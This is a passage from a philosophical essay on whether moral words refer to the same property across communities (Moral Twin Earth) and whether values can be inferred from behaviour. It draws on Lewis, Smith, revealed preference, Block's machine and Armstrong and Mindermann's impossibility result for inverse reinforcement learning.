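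2. Two communities could use "obligatory" to guide action in much the same way, although different properties fill its role in their two folk moralities.
3. In that case, by premise 1, Sonya's word and Kano's word differ in meaning and reference.
4. If the words differ in this way, Sonya and Kano can both be speaking the truth, and they are talking past each other.
5. Sonya and Kano are not talking past each other, because they really disagree.

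It follows that moral functionalism is false. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* lists several other theories that the argument threatens, including dispositional theories of value, which define value by how people are disposed to respond to things.

Horgan and Timmons also accuse moral functionalists of chauvinism, by which they mean tying a word's meaning so tightly to one group's use of it that the theory rules out real disagreements with outsiders. The complaint comes from the philosophy of mind. Functionalists used to object to theories that identify mental states with human brain states, because such theories imply that Martians made of silicon have no beliefs. Horgan and Timmons point out that the same objection applies to functionalists who define beliefs by a complete scientific account of human psychology, since Martian psychology might differ in its details. It doesn't apply to those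 who define beliefs by folk psychology, because Martians could share its broad generalisations.

Jackson might hope that a definition by folk morality is safe for the same reason, but Horgan and Timmons argue that the moral platitudes everyone accepts are too thin to single out one property for each word, a difficulty close to the permutation problem. So a folk morality rich enough to determine what "right" refers to will contain one community's standards. In 2009 they added that, on Jackson's view, beings with another folk morality would not have the concepts of goodness and rightness at all, a result they call "objectionably human-centered".

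Jackson and Pettit count it as a significant drawback that some moral disagreements may turn out to be merely verbal, but they deny that this is a problem only for moral functionalists. What people mean by their words is an empirical matter, so any theory must leave open whether two English speakers mean the same by "morally right", or whether the Croatian "moralno dobro" means "morally good". This is correct, but it doesn't answer Horgan and Timmons, whose story stipulates the empirical facts. Given those facts, an expressivist, who thinks that moral words express attitudes, can conclude from the similar attitudes on the two planets that the words mean the same, while a moral functionalist has to conclude that they don't.

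Others accept the conclusion that Sonya and Kano don't disagree. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) describes critics who recommend this to moral realists despite the intuition that the two do disagree. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons answer Jorn Sonderholm, who tried to discredit such intuitions. They treat the intuitions as evidence about meaning that other evidence could outweigh, much as linguists treat a speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical. Anyone who sets the intuitions aside therefore needs a reason to distrust them in this case.

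### Disagreement without shared meaning

Elliott and Isserow reject premise 4. They grant for the sake of argument that Sonya and Kano mean different things and that both say something true. But they think whether two people disagree depends on what those people believe, and that people can express a disagreement in words that don't contradict each other.

In one of their examples, Kano says it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and Sonya is horrified. She then finds out that on Outworld "conscious" means "able to speak". They have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, since Kano would allow people to torture a conscious being that can speak and Sonya would not. In another example, Kano and Sonya know that a match will begin the next time it rains. Kano sees storm clouds in the east and says the match will begin soon. Sonya replies that the wind is blowing from the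 west. Both remarks could be true (there might be clouds in the west that neither has seen), but she has still told him she thinks he is wrong.

Elliott and Isserow locate the conflict between Sonya's and Kano's beliefs about charity in what each of them infers. Sonya thinks that moral obligations usually give people especially weighty reasons to act, apart from any benefit to themselves, so she infers that there are such reasons to give to charity. Kano thinks the same about what he calls "obligations". Since giving to charity isn't one of them, he infers that there are no especially weighty reasons of this kind to give. These conclusions contradict each other, and neither contains a moral word. To state them, Sonya and Kano need only the ideas of a reason and of what someone ought to do all things considered, which Elliott and Isserow think even a society of purely self-interested people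 could have.

Elliott and Isserow think that this will happen in most versions of the story. The two folk moralities have to connect "obligatory" with the rest of life in similar ways, since otherwise Sonya and Kano would not seem to disagree. They also have to apply the word to different acts. Two such moralities will probably make inconsistent claims about something that both communities can describe, so at most one of them can be wholly true. Elliott and Isserow add that it may be impossible to meet both requirements, because the more alike the two roles are, the more likely it is that the same property best fills both.

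Experiments support the idea that two people can disagree without making conflicting statements. Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe's *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics* (2018) found that in some moral conflicts, people were inclined to say that the two speakers disagreed, but not that at least one of them had to be saying something incorrect. If ordinary people judge that way, their sense that Sonya and Kano disagree is only weak evidence that "obligatory" means the same on both planets.

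The reply is less convincing if a functionalist defines every normative word by its role, including "reason" and "ought all things considered", because Sonya and Kano might then mean different things by those words too. Elliott and Isserow answer that the two normative theories would still have to connect with the non-normative world in similar ways, so they would probably conflict there. But if Sonya's theory includes the claim that Earthlings tend to do what they call "obligatory", and Kano's includes the same claim about Outworlders, both claims could be true. If the theories instead included conflicting claims about how everybody behaves, Sonya and Kano would disagree about psychology, but her objection to him isn't about psychology. One of the two authors would prefer not to extend functionalism to all normative words, and the other is unsure. Their defence of Jackson is much stronger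 if he doesn't extend it that far.

They have a better answer to the charge of chauvinism. The charge assumes that only members of a community that accepts a folk morality can possess its concepts. But the guests in Lewis's detective story could also have understood a different story about X, Y and Z. Sonya understands her own folk morality by knowing that it posits certain properties, related to each other and to the rest of the world in certain ways. She can understand Kano's by thinking of properties related in other ways, and she can write it out in her own language. If she couldn't do this, she could never disagree with her own community's morality, because she couldn't consider an alternative.

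### Robinson's quasi-relativism

Robinson thinks that disputes like Sonya and Kano's are common on Earth, and that neither side need be mistaken by any neutral standard. In his main example, one speaker says that voluntary euthanasia is always wrong, because on his concept of what is right, human life is sacrosanct. The other says that it is often right, because on her concept the right act increases well-being and reduces suffering within limits set by values such as autonomy. If we take them at their word, they have different concepts, so their statements don't contradict each other. But their dispute seems quite unlike one between two people who use "sofa" for different pieces of furniture.

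To explain the difference, Robinson borrows Michael Dummett's distinction between the conditions for applying a concept and the consequences of applying it. Someone could learn to sort final chess positions into wins and losses without knowing that players try to win, but she would not yet have the concept of winning. Similarly, Robinson says that a psychopath lacks the moral concepts if he applies "right" and "wrong" as a decent person does but his feelings and actions are unaffected. The two speakers in the euthanasia example apply "right" under different conditions, but applying it has the same consequences for both, including what they will do, permit, resent and feel guilty about. Their concepts compete for this one practical role because a hospital has to have some policy on euthanasia, whereas two people can use "sofa" differently and still live together peacefully.

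Robinson calls his view quasi-relativism because it accepts the relativist's claim that both parties may be faultless but holds that they still disagree. He thinks Jackson needs something like it in case reflection leads to several mature moralities, each accepted by a different community. If each of us already means by "right" what her own future community would mean, nobody can tell which of today's moral arguments are genuine, because nobody knows who belongs to which community. If we don't yet mean what any of those communities would mean, then mature folk morality doesn't determine what we are talking about now.

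Robinson admits that he can't say how far the conditions for applying a moral concept can vary while its practical role stays the same. There must be some limit, because he agrees that we shouldn't translate a foreign word as "right" if people apply it to entirely different things. On his view, someone who wants to know whether euthanasia is right can also learn only which concepts permit it. He would say that there is no neutral answer.

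### Reference from practical role

Ralph Wedgwood uses practical role to reach the opposite conclusion, that the two communities talk about the same thing and at least one of them is wrong. His account, in *Conceptual Role Semantics for Moral Terms* (2001), resembles a well-known account of logical words. From "it is raining" and "it is cold" we may infer "it is raining and it is cold", and from that sentence we may infer either part. Only one rule for when sentences with "and" are true guarantees these inferences never lead from truth to falsehood. The rules for using "and" therefore determine how it contributes to the truth of a sentence.

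For normative words, the rule is roughly that someone who judges that one act would be a better thing for her to do than another, all things considered, is committed to preferring it. Wedgwood argues that if this rule is to lead from true judgements to correct preferences, "better" must refer to the relation that holds between two acts when it is correct for her to prefer the first. People on both planets follow the rule, so "better" refers to this relation on both, however differently they rank particular acts. If Sonya says that giving is the better thing for Kano to do and he denies it, they contradict each other.

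This explains the disagreement without appealing to shared moral opinions. It works best for overall verdicts about what to do, since many philosophers think that a person can believe that an act is morally obligatory and still reasonably prefer another. Unlike the account of "and", which gets its meaning from rules that preserve truth, the account of "better" relies on a normative word, because the rule that gives "better" its meaning leads to *correct* preferences. "Committed" seems to be normative too. Wedgwood can accept this because he isn't trying to reduce the normative to anything else, but his account still fails the circularity test.

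Naturalists have tried to get the same result without a normative word. Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2023), in *The revenge of Moral Twin Earth*, calls their approach the common functional role strategy. On this view, consequentialist and deontological properties are two ways of doing one job, such as satisfying important human needs or keeping a society stable. Before the age of exploration, people in the Americas met their nutritional needs with foods such as potatoes, maize and quinoa, and people in Southeast Asia with foods such as rice, fish and greens. Similarly, moral words on both planets could refer to whatever satisfies human needs, even though the two communities satisfy them by different codes.

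Stamatiadis-Bréhier objects that both codes might fulfil the role perfectly. One community might put keeping promises first in its friendships, while the other might forgive a broken promise if breaking it spared someone distress. If both kinds of friendship fully satisfy the need for friendship, the common role gives no reason to prefer either, and the communities could still disagree about promises even if they knew all the facts. Defenders of the strategy must then either accept controversial consequences for moral theory or make substantial assumptions about human needs that rule out one of the codes. The comparison with diets makes the problem worse, since nobody thinks one of two equally nourishing diets must be the correct one.

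In *Choosing Normative Concepts*, Matti Eklund (2017) raises a more general worry. Suppose that a community has a word, "ought*", that guides its decisions exactly as "ought" guides ours but refers to a different property. We do what we ought to do and they do what they ought* to do, without anyone making a false statement. If we ask which word we *ought* to use, we rely on our own word, and they rely on theirs if they ask which one they ought* to use. Someone who believes that reality itself favours some ways of living over others will want to say that there is a further question about which word is better to live by, but it is hard to state that question without taking a side.

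Eklund suggests that such a person should hold that practical role determines reference, so that no word could have the role of "ought" and refer to something else. Wedgwood's account would have this result. But this would help only if we had independent reason to think that reference works this way. The common functional role strategy also shows how hard it is to get a single referent from a role described in purely natural terms.

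### From theories of reference to moral conclusions

Even if philosophers settled these disputes and agreed on what makes "right" refer to a property, working out what the word refers to might not be a way to discover which acts are right. For example, if "right" refers to the best occupant of a certain role, and social scientists found that the best occupant is maximising happiness, it would follow that maximising happiness is right. But Hambly and Yeo (2025), in *Against metasemantics-first moral epistemology*, argue that this kind of reasoning fails to transmit justification from its premises to its conclusion.

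An argument can fail in this way even if it is valid and has true premises. Suppose a visitor to a zoo sees a striped animal and believes it is a zebra. If it is a zebra, it isn't a mule painted with stripes. But she can't use this inference to rule out a painted mule, because a painted mule would look the same, and she was already relying on the zoo not to have painted one. A moral argument from a theory of reference could have a similar fault. If a philosopher accepts the theory partly because it implies that torture is wrong, and would have rejected it if it had implied the opposite, she can't then cite the theory as new evidence that torture is wrong. If Hambly and Yeo are right, no one can use Jackson's definition to settle moral questions they couldn't already settle, though the definition could still be true.

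### What a learner would find

Suppose engineers train one system on the verdicts, inferences and actions of Earthlings and another on those of Outworlders. If both systems learn perfectly, the first will find the property that fills the role of "obligatory" on Earth, and will classify giving to charity as obligatory. The second will find a different property and classify giving to charity as not obligatory. Neither has fitted its data wrongly, and more data from the same planet won't make them agree. A third system, trained on the combined data, might find a property that fits the average of all the verdicts fairly well but that both communities would reject. Putnam and Nozick wrote in the same language, so a system trained on English texts is already in something like the third system's position.

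The engineers could instead have the system look for the concept that plays the practical role of guiding people's choices and prompting their guilt and blame, whatever they apply it to. This would be useful for translation, because it would help the system recognise that Kano is making a moral claim and that the Outworlders who talk about exercise are not. But once the system had found the concept on both planets, it would still find people applying it to two different sets of acts. To choose between them, it would need either a standard of correctness, which is the normative notion that Wedgwood leaves unreduced, or some further natural condition, which both sets might satisfy.

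Even within one person, the practical role can be hard to identify. Robinson mentions Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim, a man escaping from slavery, and then feels "bad and low" because he believes he has done wrong. Robinson says that Huck did what he felt was right, although neither he nor anyone around him would have called it that. But Huck feels guilty about what he calls "wrong", while he acts out of loyalty to Jim. A system that identified his values by his guilt would conclude that he had given in to temptation, as the smoker does if she sincerely wants to stop. If it went by his action instead, it would conclude that he had merely learned to repeat what his neighbours say about slavery. His use of the word, his guilt and his action are each some evidence of what he values, and a system told to find the concept that guides him would still need a way to weigh them.

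## Lewis's definition of value as what we would desire to desire

Huck Finn's guilt and his loyalty to Jim seem to express different values, and so do the smoker's habit and her wish to stop. David Lewis had a two-stage theory that could decide such cases. The first stage explains how the physical facts about a person determine what she believes and desires. The second defines value in terms of a special kind of desire. Together they would let us derive a person's values from the physical facts about her, provided that neither stage relies on the notion of value that the theory is meant to explain.

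### From physical facts to beliefs and desires

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system but nothing about him as a person. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state and history of every particle in his body, and which of these events depend on which others. The problem of radical interpretation is to get from these facts to his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis uses the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question of how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not to propose a procedure for anyone to follow.

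Lewis holds that a system of beliefs, desires and meanings is Karl's if it more or less conforms to the principles of folk psychology. He lists six of these principles, two of which matter most for values, and allows that some may be redundant and that he may have missed others.

The rationalization principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for his behaviour. Lewis uses "behaviour" to mean bodily movements, such as fingers following a certain path. He excludes descriptions like "signing a cheque", which already assume an intention. He explains "good reasons" through decision theory. Karl's action should have at least as high an expected utility as any alternative available to him at that moment. To calculate an action's expected utility, we multiply how much Karl desires each possible result by how likely he thinks it is, then add up the products.

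Suppose that the smoker gets pleasure $u$ from a cigarette, believes there is a probability $p$ that this one will make her seriously ill, and regards illness as bad to degree $d$. If going without counts as zero, the principle requires

$$u - pd \geq 0.$$

If $d$ is 100 and $p$ is 0.001, any pleasure of at least 0.1 will explain why she smokes. But other values explain it equally well. She might think smoking is harmless ($p = 0$) and barely enjoy it, or she might get no pleasure from it and smoke because she wants to be ill, which makes $d$ negative.

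The principle of charity counts against these last two interpretations. We should interpret Karl, so far as the other principles allow, as believing and desiring what he ought to, given his situation. The smoker has heard her doctor's warnings, so she ought to believe that smoking is dangerous, and she ought not to want to be ill. The principle also allows for understandable mistakes. If she had grown up among people who thought smoke cured coughs, we should attribute that error to her, because we would probably have made it too in her place. The principle doesn't settle how much pleasure she gets, since any amount from 0.1 upwards fits.

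Two further principles concern speech. People normally try to speak truthfully in their shared language, and what they are disposed to say normally shows what they believe, unless they have a reason to deceive. An interpreter can therefore treat "I want to stop" as evidence of what the smoker believes about her own desires. Lewis thought a similar principle should connect speech directly with desires, but he didn't see how to state it.

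Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, corrected the theory in a way that matters for a wish that never succeeds. He had considered Karl in isolation, but now thought that Karl's attitudes also depend on others of his kind. His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what causes the state and what it causes. A defective calculator in that state still has that number in register 17, even though the state may have quite different effects in it, because that is what the state is in calculators of its kind. Similarly, the smoker may be in a state that leads most people to give up smoking, and that state could be a desire to stop even if it has never changed what she does.

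Lewis admits that this can leave attitudes partly indeterminate. Several interpretations may fit equally well, or it may be unclear which group of creatures counts as someone's kind. People's brains might even differ so much that the relevant kind contains only one person and the ways she might have been.

### From desires to values

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) starts with the schematic definition that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis then has to explain what valuing is, what conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

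Lewis takes valuing to be a kind of desire, which explains why people are usually motivated by their values. But not every desire counts as valuing. Lewis describes an addict who wants his high and hates himself for wanting it. The addict would like to be rid of this desire and to want an ordinary, sober state of mind, which he doesn't want at present. Lewis concludes that to value something is to desire to desire it. This is a higher-order desire, because it is about one's own desires. Harry Frankfurt had used a similar unwilling addict in 1971 to explain freedom of the will.

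The smoker desires cigarettes, but she wants to lose that desire and to want to go without them, so she values going without. This fits the first stage of the theory, because her craving explains why she smokes, and her higher-order desire explains why she buys nicotine patches and avoids friends who smoke. The woman who enjoys smoking and only tells doctors what they like to hear has no such higher-order desire. If she is also glad that she wants cigarettes, she values smoking.

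Some people have few desires about their own desires. A child may love her dog without ever thinking about whether she wants to love it, and it would be strange to say she doesn't value the dog's company. Lewis could reply that a desire needn't involve a conscious thought. If the child would be upset at the thought of no longer caring about the dog, that is some evidence that she already wants to go on caring.

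Gary Watson raised a deeper objection to Frankfurt in 1975. Higher-order desires are still desires, so it is unclear why they should have more authority than the desires they are about. For example, someone might want to want a saucer of mud because an eccentric has offered to pay her for wanting it. We can exclude this case by requiring that she want the desire for its own sake. But a gay man whose upbringing taught him to loathe his desires may want, for its own sake, to be attracted to women. On Lewis's definition he values being with women, and this may well describe his present attitude accurately. It doesn't follow that being with women is a value for him, since that depends on what he would value under ideal conditions.

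Lewis's ideal conditions are those of the fullest imaginative acquaintance that is humanly possible. Someone who has little idea what it would be like to live without loyalty or love may value such a life blindly. To find out whether it is really a value, he has to imagine living it, vividly and thoroughly. The gay man would have to imagine both a life in which he was attracted to women and one in which he loved men without shame. If his wish to change would then disappear, changing isn't a value for him. Huck may wish that he wanted to hand Jim over, but he might lose that wish if he fully imagined what slavery would be like for Jim. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposed goal for an AI, is also based on what people would want under better conditions.

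If the contented smoker fully imagined emphysema, the pleasure of the first cigarette of the day, and the ease of not needing one, she might come to want to want to stop. Stopping would then be a value for her, although she doesn't value it now. A researcher who learned only what each woman values now could therefore miss that stopping is a value for both.

What counts as a value also depends on who "we" are. If "we" means all human beings, one person who imagined something fully and still didn't value it could prevent it from being a value. If "we" means the speaker and people disposed as she is, Sonya and Kano may again be talking about different things. Lewis calls his theory subjective, but denies that whatever we think about value is automatically true. He also says the theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, "but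 it comes too close for comfort".

One way to block the implication is to define value by the dispositions we actually have, even when we talk about how things might have been. Lewis doubted that this removed the worry. If people had been disposed to value seasickness, they would have used the word "value" as we do, and it would have referred to seasickness.

### Smith's fully rational agents

Michael Smith wanted a definition of rightness that did not depend on what people happen to desire. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), he tries to reconcile the claims that moral judgements express beliefs, that they have some necessary connection with motivation, and that motivation requires desire. He sees his theory as compatible with Lewis's because one could derive a theory of rightness from a theory of value. *The Refined Moral Problem* (Smith 2023) summarises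 the version in his 1994 book, *The Moral Problem*. To judge that an act is right is to believe that we would all converge on a desire to do it if we were fully rational. This belief can be connected with motivation because someone who holds it but has no desire to do the act is irrational by her own standards.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) describes a fully rational person as neither mistaken nor ignorant about how to achieve her aims. How strongly she desires a means matches how strongly she desires the aim and how confident she is that the means will work. She has vividly imagined what she might want, and her basic desires are general and form a coherent, unified set. Since two people could meet all these conditions and still want different things, Smith adds that every possible being who met them would have to agree. He doesn't think agreement among actual people is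 enough, because even if everybody happened to want only as much pleasure as possible, that would be an accident, and people in another possible world might agree on something else.

In Smith's theory, a person's fully rational counterpart advises her rather than setting an example to copy. The smoker's counterpart could perhaps leave a packet of cigarettes on the table unopened, but she would want the actual smoker to throw it away. Smith's own example is a choice between an apple and a chocolate. The counterpart would eat the apple, but she might want the actual person to eat the chocolate if that person could resist it only through painful self-control.

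Smith now thinks that his argument for convergence failed. He had expected rational people to come to agree because they would revise their moral beliefs in response to arguments, and their desires would follow. But the conclusions of moral arguments are only as credible as their premises. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who have each considered the other's premises and rejected them. One ends up with utilitarian desires, and the other with desires based on duties that people could agree on. Smith can't say that one of them is mistaken because he fails to want what is desirable, since his theory defines what is desirable by what ideal reasoners would agree on. In 1994 he had tried to exclude people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he never showed how to identify these faults without assuming which desires were correct.

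Smith has replaced the argument with one about what it is to be a good example of an agent. He thinks we can rank agents by how reliably they do what they have reason to do, just as we can rank parasites by how successfully they live off their hosts without approving of any of them. If an agent's reasons depend only on her own coherent desires, she is vulnerable to conflict between her earlier and later desires, and to interference from other people. Smith argues that an ideal agent would therefore want everyone to be able to learn how to achieve their aims and to achieve them, and would want not to interfere with anyone's use of these abilities. The smoker would then have some reason to stop, whatever she now desires, insofar as smoking will damage her ability to pursue her aims later.

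This probably doesn't avoid the circle. Smith prefers a theory of reasons, other things equal, if it implies that ideal agents would act on their reasons more reliably. But if people have reason to do only what they will do anyway, everyone is perfectly reliable. Smith could reply that people who have reasons can be criticized for ignoring them, which this theory doesn't allow. That seems right, but it relies on an understanding of reasons that we had before we ranked any agents. His new argument is an improvement because it assumes no particular moral view, but it still doesn't explain "reason" to someone who lacks the idea.

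### Circles in "ideal", "rational" and charity

Lewis can state his definition without the word "ideal": something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to desire to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as humanly possible. He chose this condition over others, such as calmness or complete knowledge, because it seemed to give the right results, and recognising the right results takes some grasp of value. That doesn't make the definition circular, because anyone who defines a familiar word uses their understanding of it to choose the definition.

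It is less clear whether imagining a prospect as fully as possible is the right condition. A patient who imagines the surgeon's knife very vividly may stop wanting an operation that would save her life. Lewis could answer that she should imagine dying of her illness just as fully. This helps, but people can't hold everything in mind at once. If we have to say that she should give each prospect the attention it *deserves*, the definition again depends on a normative word.

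Lewis can explain "rational" more easily than Smith can. As *What Would Lewis Do?* notes, Lewis thinks agents are rational insofar as they maximise expected value, which he defines mathematically from their beliefs and desires. Someone with terrible aims can therefore still be rational in this sense.

Charity presents a more serious problem because Lewis defines value in terms of desire, desire partly in terms of charity, and charity in terms of what people ought to desire. If people ought to desire what is valuable, the definition is circular. Lewis considers a slightly different objection, that an interpreter's view of what Karl ought to desire is only the interpreter's opinion. He agrees, and asks, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a fair reply to someone who is interpreting Karl, but it doesn't remove "ought" from the definition.

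His more careful version of charity does. Let $E$ stand for a person's lifetime of evidence, $B$ for her beliefs and $D$ for her desires. Lewis requires that there be some method of reasoning $M$ and some system of basic values $V$ such that

$$B \approx M(E) \quad\text{and}\quad D \approx V(B),$$

with the same $M$ and $V$ for Karl as for us. In other words, Karl's beliefs should be roughly those that our way of reasoning would produce from his evidence, and his desires should be roughly those that our basic values would produce from his beliefs. "Roughly" allows for differences in training, since Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel. $V$ is just a rule that leads from beliefs to desires, so calling its contents "values" doesn't assume that they are good.

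This version still mentions our desires, which also need interpretation. But an interpreter could solve for everyone together, as the guests in the detective story solved for X, Y and Z. Charity would then require only that people largely share their basic values.

Another difficulty is that too many rules could count as $V$. If Karl believes he was born on a Tuesday and we don't believe that we were, a single rule could give him almost any desires by treating people with that belief differently from everyone else. In another paper from 1983, Lewis required interpreters to prefer natural contents to contrived ones. For example, they should ascribe a basic desire for a long life rather than a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. He thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that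 this isn't a value judgment. If he was right, charity passes the circularity test. If people call the first desire more natural only because it is more reasonable, charity still contains a hidden normative standard. This also matters for June Ku's later specification of a goal for an AI, which uses a principle of charity too.

### Revealed preference

An economic theory connects preferences with choices much more directly. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers without assuming anything about their feelings of satisfaction. If a shopper buys a packet of cigarettes when she could have afforded a paperback instead, she has revealed a preference for the cigarettes. She is consistent if she doesn't later buy the paperback when she could have afforded the cigarettes. If her choices satisfy a somewhat stronger version of this condition, an economist can represent them with a utility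 function and use it to predict what she will buy when prices change.

Some economists treat choices as evidence of preferences, while others think preferences are just patterns of choice. In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a purely choice-based economics. They argued that economic theories are about choices, not the brain, so evidence about the brain can't refute them. This seems reasonable if the aim is to predict how a tax will affect cigarette sales. Gul and Pesendorfer had also shown in 2001 that choices can reveal more inner conflict than one might expect. A person who fears temptation may prefer a menu with only salad to one with salad and a burger, even though the second gives her more options. Similarly, the smoker who wants to stop might pay extra for a hotel where she couldn't buy cigarettes.

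Critics reply that a choice depends on more than preference. Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the last apple in the bowl to avoid being rude. Someone who looked only at her choices would wrongly conclude that her tastes were inconsistent. Daniel Hausman pointed out that choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her. An economist can describe the options in more detail, for instance as "taking the last apple" or "living in the belief that Juliet is dead", but to know which details matter, she has to know something about what people believe and care about.

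If two women make the same choices in every situation, we can't tell them apart by their revealed preferences, even those revealed by their choices of menus. A defender of revealed preference can accept this and say that economists have no use for any remaining difference. But someone who wants to know what the women value has a reason to look for a different theory.

### Block's machine and the meaning of "merely behavioural"

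In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently but, he thought, has no more intelligence than a toaster. Its programmers write down and store every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. When a person types something, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

Nobody could build the machine, because its list would have more entries than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that this doesn't matter to the question of what intelligence is, since a definition that would count such a machine as intelligent is wrong whether or not the machine exists. The machine would probably display its programmers' intelligence, as some people say, but this supports Block, because it means a machine can have intelligent conversations by using someone else's intelligence.

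We can imagine a robot that works the same way and copies the smoker for a day. Its table lists the movements she would make in response to every possible sequence of sights and sounds. It reaches for cigarettes when she would, and it sounds as sincere as she does when it says "I want to stop." But it has no craving and doesn't want to stop.

It isn't obvious that Lewis's theory gives this result. The principles in *Radical Interpretation* mostly connect attitudes with evidence, speech and movement. An interpreter could assign to the robot, at each point in its table, the beliefs and desires the smoker would have at that point, and rationalization and charity would hold about as well for the robot as for her. But Lewis adds that interpreters should identify attitudes with particular physical states, picked out by their causal roles. The smoker has a single belief that smoking is dangerous,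 which helps cause her fear at an X-ray, her answer to the doctor and her decision to hide the packet from her daughter. The robot has a separate table entry for each of these responses, and an engineer could delete one without affecting the others, so no state of the robot has the causal role of the smoker's belief. Without this causal requirement, Lewis's theory comes very close to behaviourism.

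The smoker and the robot would behave differently after brain surgery or a dose of nicotine, as a behaviourist might point out, but surgery and drugs act directly on their internal workings. If "behaviour" includes the effects of any such interference, two agents will behave alike only if they also work alike internally, and a behaviourist who accepts this has become a functionalist.

A definition of value is merely behavioural if it makes a person's values depend only on her policy, which is what she would do in response to any sensory input. Researchers can use behaviour as evidence of values under a definition that isn't merely behavioural, and such a definition needn't appeal to anything non-physical. Lewis assumes that two people who are physically identical can't differ in their beliefs and desires, but two people who only behave alike can.

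By this standard Lewis's theory passes the behaviour test, since only one of the two women has a higher-order desire to stop. The difference would matter to a doctor with a drug that reduces craving, because the drug would help the first woman do what she already wants to want, while the second might only lose a pleasure. The doctor could not tell from their behaviour which woman was which, unless she gave one of them the drug or already knew something about how their desires produced their choices.

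## Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour and simplicity do not fix preferences

An AI that had to work out the smoker's values would face the doctor's problem even with far better data. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that knowing what a person would do in every situation isn't enough to deduce her preferences. They argue that Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, doesn't solve the problem either.

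### Planners and rewards

Even the IRL methods that allow for errors mostly treat them as random noise, but many human errors are systematic. People forget things, hold false beliefs, and give up large future benefits for small immediate ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe a person by two things, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is the procedure, rational or flawed, that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all her biases as well as her skill. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy $\pi$ that she actually follows if

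$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows a person's policy $\pi$ completely. Watching her for longer would then teach the observer nothing, and the only question left is which compatible pair of planner and reward function describes her.

One of the smoker's evenings shows how much the pairs can differ. She either smokes or doesn't, and each choice may bring one reward that evening and another the next morning. The table gives the sum of the two. In the first three rows, the morning reward is zero. In the last row, smoking brings a reward of 0.2 at once, while not smoking brings nothing that evening but 1 the next morning, when she wakes up breathing easily.

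| Planner | Total from smoking | Total from going without | What an AI serving the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Keep her supplied with cigarettes |
| Reward-minimising | −1 | 0 | Take her cigarettes away |
| Habitual | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |
| Short-sighted | 0.2 | 1 | Help her go without |

All four pairs predict that she will smoke every evening. The rational planner picks the option with the larger total reward, and the reward-minimising planner picks the one with the smaller. The habitual planner smokes regardless of the rewards, and the short-sighted planner considers only her reward that evening.

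The second and fourth rows are not equivalent, although the AI tries to stop her smoking in both. If she minimises her rewards, she presumably does so in everything she does. She eats dinner, visits her daughter and stays out of the traffic, so her reward function must favour hunger, loneliness and being run over, and the AI would try to bring these about.

Less bizarre pairs can also conflict. In the discussion of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the proof, one participant imagines an AI that decides a man drinks coffee only because he can't wake up without it, and helps him drink less. Another AI might notice he would seek out heroin once he had tried it, and conclude he wants heroin and is making a mistake by never trying it. Both accounts can fit everything he does.

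### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function, as the habitual planner does. The smoker's behaviour is therefore compatible with a reward for smoking, for not smoking, or for anything else. They call this a no-free-lunch result, after older theorems about the limits of search methods that make no assumptions about the problem.

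To measure the cost of serving the wrong reward function, they use regret in a technical sense that has nothing to do with feelings. Let $V^{\pi}_R(s)$ be the total reward that an agent can expect if it follows $\pi$ from state $s$, and let $V^{*}_R(s)$ be the most that any policy could achieve. Then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V^{*}_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s).$$

If the smoker is in fact short-sighted, an AI that keeps her supplied gets her 0.2 when she could have had 1, so the regret is 0.8 per evening. If she is rational, an AI that takes her cigarettes away gets her 0 instead of 1, so the regret is 1.

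A cautious AI might look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever reward function is correct. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proved a limit on how far this can succeed. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi',\, R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)(s).$$

Every policy risks at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have. This follows from comparing a reward function $R$ with its negative, $-R$. Measured by $R$, the regret for $R$ is the best possible total minus the actual total, and the regret for $-R$ is the actual total minus the worst possible total. The two regrets add up to the gap between best and worst, so at least one of them is half that gap or more. In the smoker's evening, if each reward can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the totals can differ by up to 4. An AI that always gives her a cigarette risks a regret of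 4, and so does an AI that never gives her one. An AI that tosses a coin each evening risks a regret of 2 on average, and no other policy does better.

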